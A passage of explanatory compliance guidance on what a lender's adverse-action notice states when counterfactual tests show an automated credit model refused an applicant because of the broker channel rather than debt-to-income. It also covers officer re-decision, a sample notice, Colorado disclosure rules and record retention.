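Suppose a model refuses an applicant whose debt payments are 48% of income and gives the explanation "debt payments too high for income". If tests on edited copies of the file show that the broker, not the debts, caused the refusal, the lender can't cite the debts as the reason in its notice to the applicant.

If the model's refusal stands, the reason depends on the pattern across the edited files:

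| What the tests show | Reason the notice should give |
|---|---|
| Only the debts matter | Debt payments relative to income |
| Only the broker matters | Application received through a broker |
| Either one is enough | Both |
| The model needs both | Both |

The federal sample form doesn't list the broker as a reason for refusal, so the lender would have to write it in the "other" box. The lender would then be accurately disclosing that it refused someone on a ground its own policy doesn't allow. Accuracy wouldn't make the refusal lawful. If the lender used brokers as a stand-in for national origin, for instance, it could still be liable for intentional discrimination.

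The lender would do better to set the model's result aside before sending anything and have an officer decide the application. The officer should be free to approve the loan and preferably shouldn't see the model's recommendation. The debts become the real reason for refusal if the officer compares 48% with the 43% limit and refuses, but not if the officer only signs the model's refusal. The difference matters for the broker's other client, whose debts are 30% of income, because a real decision under the lender's policy would give that client the loan.

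The main part of the applicant's notice could then read:

> We have refused your application for a $5,000 loan. The principal reason is that your monthly debt payments of $1,250 are 48% of your income, and our limit is 43%. An automated system first assessed your application, but a loan officer made this decision without using its result.

Regulation B doesn't require the percentages, but they let the applicant check the calculation and see that payments of $1,118 or less would meet the limit. The lender would add its name and address, the standard federal statement on credit discrimination, and the name of the agency that supervises it. If the debt figures came from a credit report, the lender would also need to include the credit-reporting notice.

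In Colorado, the additional disclosure depends on whether the system materially influenced the decision, which is unlikely if the officer never saw its output. If the officer did see it, the last sentence would be false, and the lender should describe the system's role and include the information about review and correction. Sending that information in every case would be simpler than arguing later about whether it was required.

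The file should show how the lender reached the reason it gave:

| Item | Why the lender needs it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, application channel and other data used | Regulation B | 25 months |
| The notice and its specific reasons | Regulation B | 25 months |
| Model version and later changes | Proof of compliance in Colorado, if its law applies | Three years |
| The edited files and the model's decisions on them | Regulation B if this is a self-test, and Colorado if the lender needs them as proof | 25 months or three years |
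| Who reconsidered the application, when, and what they saw | Proof that the stated reason is the officer's | No separate period |

Keeping everything for three years would satisfy both sets of retention periods, unless an investigation or lawsuit requires longer. The officer's new note can also go into the training archive, preferably marked to show that the officer decided without the model.

The test results affect other applicants too. If the same version of the model refused 200 broker clients and the lender gave them all "debts" as the reason, some of those notices were probably false, and the lender should rerun those files. It also can't keep sending the same explanation. In Colorado, a lender that knows its reasons are wrong and keeps using them risks losing the 60 days it would otherwise have to correct the problem.
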